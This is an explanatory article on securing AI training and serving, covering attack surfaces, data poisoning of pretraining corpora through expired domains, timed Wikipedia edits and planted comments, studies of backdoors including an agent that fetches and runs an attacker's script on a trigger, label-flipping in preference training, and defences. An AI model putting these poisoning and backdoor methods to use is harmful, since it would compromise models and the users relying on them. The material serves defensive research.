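# Securing the Training and Serving of AI Systems Beyond the Prompt

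## The parts of an AI system and how attackers reach them

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems, and the data and machines behind them, from people who want to misuse, alter, disrupt or copy them. In the best-known attacks, a user words a request so that a chatbot ignores its restrictions, and the operator responds with filters that read requests and block some of them. Attackers can also get in through the chatbot's training, or through the software that runs it and the machines it runs on, which often serve many customers at once. Request filters do little to stop most of these attacks.

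### From web text to an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a fixed procedure for calculating with an enormous set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and they then determine what the model computes.

The Apertus models, which Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre built openly, are a convenient example because *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents nearly every stage. The two models have 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team collected text, mostly from the web, removed personal information, and left out sites whose owners had opted out of automated collection. The first version then learned from 15 trillion tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the software replaces with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The first Apertus models had a vocabulary of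 131,072 entries.

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a training mix of 6 trillion tokens drawn from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. A page that an attacker plants on the web therefore has to get through both cleaning and selection before it can affect the model.

The first and largest training stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The program then works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the direction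 that lowers the error:

w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here w stands for the weights, g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from the n texts in the current batch, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this update many times. A planted text adds one term to the sum, of the same form as the others, and the calculation does not depend on who wrote the text or why.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The Apertus team first trained the model on sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning). It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training makes successful attempts more likely. Next, it trained the model on pairs of answers in which a judge had preferred one to the other. The team published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, for each main stage. Version 1.5 started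 from the version 1.0 checkpoints, so any hidden behaviour in them would have been present when the new training began.

To offer the model as a service, an operator copies a checkpoint to a server, where a serving program loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors. When a request arrives, the program converts it to tokens and answers in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt together and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time; each step reads all the stored keys and values and adds a new pair at every layer. This store, called the KV cache, means the model doesn't have to recompute the earlier text at every step. Users notice prefill mainly as a delay before the first piece of the answer appears. *InferScale* (2026) describes prefill as a major component of this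 delay, which is called the time to first token.

The KV cache takes up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, for L layers, H sets of keys and values per layer, D numbers in each key or value, S tokens and b bytes per number. A typical 70-billion-weight model (80 layers, 8 sets, 128 numbers, 2 bytes) needs 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for one request of 128,000 tokens. Operators therefore have a strong reason to reuse what they have already computed. In prefix caching, a new request that begins with the same text as an earlier one reuses that part of the earlier request's cache. *Tutti* (2026) reports that this cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%. Sharing the cache between customers also weakens privacy, since what one customer sent can make another customer's request run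 faster.

Many services also log requests, answers and user ratings, and some train on the logs. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on the inputs, outputs and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt. Under such a policy, text that a user enters as a prompt can later become training data.

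### Three attack surfaces

An attacker can act at three places on the path from web page to answer. The prompt layer is all the input the model receives during use, and the filters on that input. The inference pipeline is the software, memory and hardware that load the trained model and compute its answers. The learning engine is the data, reward signals, training code and machines that set or change the model's weights.

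Poisoning is an attack on the learning engine in which the attacker changes training data, feedback or updates so that the model learns what the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a property of the input or a situation, and the model behaves normally without it.

| | Prompt layer | Inference pipeline | Learning engine |
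|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Text or images that the model will read | A route into the serving software or its machines, or an account that shares them | Some of the training data, feedback or code, or a checkpoint that others build on |
| When the attack happens | During use | While the model loads or runs | Before release, or before the next update |
| How long the effect lasts | One conversation, or as long as a planted document stays in place | Until the operator evicts the intruder and fixes the flaw; stolen data stays stolen | As long as anyone uses those weights or models built from them |
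| What repairs it | Deleting the input, better filters, narrower permissions | Patches, new passwords and keys, clean reinstallation | Retraining from clean data or from an earlier checkpoint |

The last row matters most for defenders. An operator can delete a malicious document as soon as someone finds it, but retraining a model may mean processing trillions of tokens again. Repairs that need less computation are unreliable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

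### What a perfect input filter would miss

Even a filter that blocked every message with harmful content and passed all others would let through a harmless phrase that triggers a backdoor in a chatbot's weights. Red Hat, a software company, gives an invented example of a customer-support chatbot fine-tuned by an outside vendor. The chatbot behaves well unless a message contains the phrase "invoice reset code:", which makes it give a harmful instruction or leak details of internal procedures. A good trigger of this kind reads like ordinary business text but is rare, since a phrase that customers used every day would soon expose the backdoor. A second filter on the chatbot's answers might catch a plainly harmful instruction, but it would have more trouble catching internal details that look like normal support advice.

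Suppose the serving program has a bug in how it unpacks incoming requests. An attacker can send a polite greeting in a malformed request that makes the program run the attacker's commands, and the filter will check only the greeting. If the bug is instead in an administrative connection to the server, the attack may never pass through the filter.

A thief with an employee's password can copy the weight file from storage and run the model on other machines without the chatbot's filters. The theft also makes the original service easier to attack. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a volunteer software-security community, points out that someone with a copy of a model can prepare input attacks efficiently and without anyone noticing. The attacker can try thousands of wordings in private and send the company only the one that works.

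### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers, from generative ones, which produce text or images. They then classify attacks along four dimensions.

Attacks differ in the stage of the lifecycle they target, training or deployment, and in the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops others from getting timely use of the system. An integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about people in the training data or about the model itself. For generative systems there is also misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

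The third dimension is capability. An attacker of a generative system may be able to query it or to control its training data, its weights, or outside resources that it will read, such as a web page. The fourth dimension, knowledge, ranges from white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, to black-box attacks, which assume little beyond the ability to use it. The main attacks fit these dimensions as follows.

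| Attack | Stage | Usual goal | Capability | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Training | Any of the four | Training data | Learning engine |
| Tampered checkpoint ("model poisoning") | Training | Integrity, privacy | Weights | Learning engine |
| Adversarial example | Deployment | Integrity | The input itself | Prompt layer |
| Jailbreak (a prompt that defeats restrictions) | Deployment | Misuse | Queries | Prompt layer |
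| Indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads) | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy | Outside resources | Prompt layer |
| Extraction of training data or of the model by querying | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | Prompt layer |

The table has no column for the attacker's knowledge because it varies within each row. Limited knowledge is also less of a barrier than it sounds. An attacker without access to a model can often train a substitute, develop a white-box attack against it, and use the same attack on the real target. Against image classifiers and similar systems, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

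The table omits most of the inference pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave break-ins at the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity. They make a partial exception for side channels, which leak information through how a computation runs (such as its timing or electromagnetic emissions), because researchers have used these to reconstruct models. The taxonomy covers the learning engine and the prompt layer well, but an organisation that used it as a complete checklist would overlook server bugs and stolen passwords.

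Vassilev and colleagues caution that most defences are in use because they have seemed to work so far. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs of security under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

### Cases on the boundary

Some attacks, such as adversarial examples, involve both the prompt layer and the learning engine. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. The standard method resembles training, but instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the error, the attacker keeps them fixed and nudges each pixel of the input in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely. The altered input arrives through the prompt layer, but the weakness it exploits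 comes from training, even though nobody has tampered with the training. One of the more durable defences, adversarial training, adds such examples with correct labels to the training data, though this usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Attackers in the field may use simpler methods, such as cropping and blurring. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples made in such ways among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain.

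A language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, and prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions where the application's designer expected data. The injected words work through their meaning, whereas an adversarial example need not mean anything. The two overlap in one case, where researchers have used gradients or other automated search to find strings, sometimes gibberish, that make a language model comply with almost any request they are appended to. Vassilev and colleagues classify these as direct prompting attacks, although some of the search techniques descend from adversarial examples against text classifiers.

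Retrieved documents and agent memory can also affect a model through either the prompt or training. Many chatbots look up relevant documents and paste them into the prompt, and agents (systems in which a model takes actions through software tools) keep notes from one session to the next. Researchers call planting a document in such a collection "knowledge base poisoning", although the document acts only through the prompt. It does not change the weights, and deleting it ends its influence on later answers. But if an operator fine-tunes on the collection, or on logs of conversations that drew on it, the planted text becomes poisoning in the strict sense, and deleting the original no longer helps.

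Altering the weights on a serving machine is also a mixed case. The attacker gets in through the inference pipeline, and the result can resemble a backdoor, but reloading a verified copy of the weights fixes it without retraining.

The three-way division is useful, but others divide the system differently. The OWASP AI Exchange comes closest, with threats during development, threats through input and other threats at runtime. It sorts threats by when they occur and how the attacker gets in, so the theft of a weight file is a development threat if it happens on a training machine and a runtime threat if it happens on a server. Microsoft's *AI architecture layers* has a usage layer, an application layer and a platform layer. The platform layer holds the training data, the weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, so a poisoned dataset and a server bug belong to the same layer. Red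 Hat instead extends the stages of ordinary software development, treating datasets as the inputs to a build and weights as its output, so that a team can apply the origin and integrity checks it already uses for code.

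## Poisoned documents in pretraining data

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to change what a language model learns in pretraining. To succeed, attackers must get their text through crawlers and filters they don't control, and the text must change the model in a way that lasts through post-training. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, and their numbers are harder to combine than they first appear.

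### Expired domains and timed edits

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter some of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an outsider to do so.

Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images was expensive and raised copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloaded the images from those addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images to people who downloaded the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the curator and the later user see different things at the same address. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. New datasets had the same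 weakness. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own machines by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the set) and training an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials.

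The other method exploits Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and any vandalism present when an article is copied stays in that snapshot. The copying software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could use the timing of one snapshot to predict when each article would be copied for the next, mostly to within about 30 minutes. The attacker could then edit an article just before it was copied, leaving volunteers too little time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores the account bans and rate limits that would stop such a large campaign. Across the other languages they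 studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

They found no sign that anyone had used the domain method. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, and found one match, a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Both methods depend on sources that the attacker can identify in advance, and those sources make up only a small part of a modern text corpus. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of ordinary web pages, and an attacker can't know which of those pages a developer will keep.

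### From a blog comment to a training corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, propose a way round this uncertainty. The attacker uses automated accounts to post comments on a great many sites, as propagandists do on social media, and relies on some of them getting through. To estimate how many would, the team developed a method called HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

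P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment stays in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first factor they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comment systems on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the software that reduces a web page to plain text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules about such things as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, which comes to 5.5% overall. Hence:

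0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, not much above the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. When a language model reworded the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, the pass rate did not rise significantly.

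Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as the attacker's target because Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that this many were enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 surviving documents. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would have to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

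Other factors make the attack harder. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment systems accepted posts from people without an account. The estimate also ignores moderators and spam filters, because saved pages don't show their effects. The team tested posting only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones, and used a single set of filters. A company's private crawler and filters may behave quite differently.

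HalfLife can also rule out routes for poisoning, such as online advertising. Advertising networks place outsiders' content on millions of pages, but the advertisements load from other servers after the page opens. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in saved pages. Loading the pages in a full browser did not help, because most advertisements then appeared in sealed frames whose text the crawler could not read.

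### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models look safe, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including some of every size, were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of computing. In this half, the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The rest, with 600 million or 2 billion weights, trained on half or twice the standard amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

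Each of these documents contained a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They considered the attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack did not work. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

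The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. The poison worked somewhat less well when many poisoned examples were in one batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

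Gibberish was a convenient choice because researchers can measure it in a model that has had no post-training, but few attackers would want it, except to make a model fail on particular web pages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The first Apertus models, for instance, were trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the largest training set in the study.

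The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, mostly nonsense, while the comments in the HalfLife estimate were a few dozen words of fluent English. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor, so the figure of 190,000 pages is best read as a lower bound on the attacker's work. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into the corpus, and that the number of documents matters less. Someone who could guarantee a place for one poisoned page could make the page longer.

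### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a much more dangerous behaviour through all of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. (Attackers can poison preferences and rewards too, but that requires access to a different part of the learning engine.) When the trigger appears, the backdoored agent downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so can change what the attack does even after training ends.

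The team compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were fake chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary technical prose, such as a change log or a forum answer, that presented the connection between trigger and command as fact. A language model wrote the documents across 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each and up to 50 styles, so that the connection appeared in many settings.

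They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker must later place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request if their machine has such a path, without further action by the attacker. They tested only paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

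The table gives attack success rates after all post-training. In the first three numeric columns, a test request counts as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the malicious command. The last column gives the share of individual tries that did so.

| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
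| Declarations, rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Demonstrations, file path | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrations, rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-weight model, its success rate averaged 30.2% before fine-tuning, then was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so post-training made the backdoor more effective. A developer who tested for it straight after pretraining could easily have missed it.

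Ordinary quality tests would not have detected it either. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks. On requests without the trigger, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries after post-training.

Declarations worked better, which is surprising because demonstrations look much more like what the agent does in use. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something closer to a belief, which nothing in post-training contradicts. They did not test this explanation directly.

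The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens or about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. At HalfLife's rate, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages to get that many documents into a corpus through comments. Smaller doses were far less effective. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests in 32 tries. With 250 documents, neither it nor the smaller models ever did. Souly and colleagues' 250-document result therefore does not carry over to this behaviour, at least at these model sizes.

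### Count, proportion and model size

These results leave open whether the count or the proportion of poison decides the outcome for more complex backdoors. With 50,000 declarations and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The larger models had larger corpora, so the proportion of poison fell from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01%. The success rate neither stayed constant like the count nor fell steadily with the proportion. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and chance can change the result substantially. In the main experiment, three runs of the 4-billion-weight model that differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0% with this trigger.

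Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it more often. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in an agent with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and the backdoor became common from about 1,000. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the threshold was higher for this more complicated behaviour.

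Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on the same poisoned corpus, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% reflects size alone. Graf and colleagues found the opposite tendency in a different test. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice. With 0.1% poison, pretraining shifted this preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

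The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The preference had no trigger and was only a modest tilt in probabilities, which general training in how to answer questions might easily remove. The poison also consisted of questions and answers, more like the demonstrations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues than the declarations that worked well. It came from only 40 examples per pair of companies, compared with half a million varied documents. The ranges of model size also barely overlap. But the demonstrations in the agent experiment worked slightly better as models grew, so the form of the poison can't be the whole explanation.

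The agent result is more worrying for developers of large models, because it concerns a harmful action and comes from the larger models. But three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights, are weak evidence of what happens in models many times bigger. Testing both kinds of poison with the same post-training at every size would help more than another extrapolation.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer some mathematics on a neighbouring question: how much worse a model becomes at ordinary text as the corrupted share of its training data, ε, grows. In their training runs the relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed a power law:

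Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C is a constant. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. They prove that under the usual smoothness assumptions a should be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. But a can differ from 2 when much of the useful information is in rare, extreme examples. In a simplified regression model with this property, they derive an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful, where q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. If q is 4, cutting the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage about fivefold in the first case and 32-fold in the second.

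So the proportion of poisoned documents matters for general damage, and how much it matters depends on the ratio of data to parameters. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, and the theory can't settle the dispute about them. The difference plausibly arises because every clean document counteracts general corruption, but hardly any contain the attacker's trigger, so adding more clean documents does little to make the model unlearn it.

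### Defences on the data

The simplest defence is an allow-list, which limits collection to approved sources. It would exclude most pages that an attacker sets up, but attackers could still edit Wikipedia, comment on respectable sites, or buy lapsed domains that once belonged to trustworthy owners. Strict lists also exclude most of the web text on which pretraining depends, and Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted domains "ad-hoc at best" for an archive as varied as Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues suggest more selective measures, in which developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare successive crawls of a page to see what outsiders have added. This would block the route they discovered, but it would also remove genuine discussion and would not stop an attacker who writes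 the page itself.

Cryptographic hashes protect against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes even slightly. If the curator publishes a hash for each image, users can discard any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes, but three later datasets did not include them. Hashes also reject files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A more tolerant kind of hash would accept those images, but attackers can craft pictures that fool it. Neither kind helps if the content was poisoned before the curator first saw it.

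Wikipedia could defend against timed edits by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours, which Carlini and colleagues estimate would protect about 90% of them from an edit made at a random moment. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. Carlini and colleagues found that volunteers had reverted about half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. Both measures assume that somebody recognises the edit as malicious, which is less likely for rarely visited articles and for languages with few moderators, and Common Crawl has no moderators.

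Deduplication removes repeated documents. It made no difference in the HalfLife tests, probably because two different articles with the same comment are still different documents. Varied declarations would be even harder to catch this way.

Quality filters do better because they reject most pages of any kind, but they are designed to find bad writing. More specialised screening has had mixed results, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples written as ordinary, relevant text. Most configurations found none. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean that it caught all the poison and flagged nothing else. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that survived word-frequency filters, paraphrasing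 and language-model judges, including a judge given a full description of the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) is more encouraging. It looks for patterns that many examples share, on the reasoning that poisoned examples must all push the model the same way. It suppressed a range of attacks on image-and-text data across 19 configurations, but it also removes harmless examples from clean corpora, and an attacker who knows the method may be able to evade it.

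If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a filter makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a new filter removed 90% of the planted comments that now get through. The attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300, which is more work but still feasible with automated accounts. To stop a patient attacker, the filter would have to catch nearly every planted comment, and a filter that strict would probably discard a lot of good text too.

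To improve quality, some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This also destroys crude poison. Graf and colleagues had a small commercial model rewrite at least 250 poisoned documents of each type, one paragraph at a time. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%, so a backdoor like the gibberish one would mostly disappear. For poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, and the backdoor doesn't work without the trigger. Planted claims that one company's products are better survived in 65.3%, since a faithful rephrasing keeps a page's false claims. Declarations about file paths read more like such claims than like gibberish, so they might survive too, but Graf and colleagues did not test them.

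Governments have concentrated on record-keeping. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK warn developers not to assume that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. They recommend recording where data comes from in a signed ledger that allows additions but no silent changes, verifying each dataset before ingesting it, and protecting it with hashes and digital signatures. They also advise buyers to ask data and model suppliers to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data.

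These measures work well against someone who tampers with a dataset after collection. They also make it easier to trace a poisoned document to its source and find other documents from that source. But a signature on a poisoned web page proves only that the page hasn't changed since the developer collected it, and a supplier can honestly certify a corpus whose poison nobody has noticed. The agencies ask developers to check for malicious material "as much as possible" before ingestion, but developers can do little to detect fluent poisoned text when they don't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and should also check commands before an agent runs them. Developers can scan the finished model for backdoors as well.

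## Poisoned fine-tuning data, rewards and user feedback

Hu and colleagues used clean post-training data, but commercial developers can seldom be sure that theirs is. They buy preference labels from annotators, download public problem sets, train on answers from other models and collect votes from users, and an attacker could supply any of this data. Attackers also need much less text than in pretraining. In one experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough. What attackers can achieve depends on what each stage of post-training optimises.

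### What each stage optimises

| Stage | Data that enters | Usual suppliers | What training increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with sample answers | Hired writers, other models, public datasets | Probability of the sample answers |
| Reward model, then PPO | Pairs of answers with a label for the better one | Annotators, users | Score from a learned reward model |
| DPO | The same kind of pairs | Annotators, users | Probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones |
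| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Problems with checkable solutions, and the program that checks them | Public problem sets, web pages, generated tasks; the developer's engineers for the program | Probability of answers that pass the check |

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to sample answers, so a poisoned example only has to pair a request with the answer the attacker wants.

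In the older method of preference training, the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer labelled better and y⁻ is the other answer. An annotator who flips the label swaps y⁺ and y⁻. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes such an annotator, who can change labels but not texts, as arguably the most realistic attacker at this stage. Suppose the reward model already scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer. The strength of the correction is 1 minus σ of the score gap, which is 0.12 for a correct label and 0.88 for a flipped one, so the correction from a flipped label is about seven times as strong as the correction from a correct label on the same pair.

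The developer next trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_sft)

where π is the model in training and π_sft is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

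Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It uses the pair loss above, but replaces the score r with β × log(π(y|x) / π_sft(y|x)), which grows as an answer becomes more probable than it was after supervised fine-tuning. Flipped labels therefore affect the main model directly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no preference labels, since a program called a verifier checks the answers. In the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers each problem several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

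A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58. If only one answer succeeds, it gets +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group. If all eight succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the group. A behaviour with a 5% chance per answer appears at least once in about a third of groups of eight, since 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34. If the reward rule happens to favour that behaviour, repeated updates can make it common.

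### Two weak attacks on one model

Researchers have usually poisoned one training stage at a time. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned several stages of the same run. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, three from Qwen3 and one from Llama 3.

Their fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. To poison one of these refusals, the team added a fixed, ordinary-sounding sentence to the request as a trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%, and the model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger.

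After DPO or PPO on clean preference data, the attack success rate was near zero in all four models. But attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could also flip preference labels on triggered prompts, as these results for DPO on the smallest model show.

| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Flipped pairs in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
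| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget should split it between the stages. But the gain over flipping 1.5% of the pairs is modest, and the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples, which may take an attacker more or less effort than half a percent of the preference pairs.

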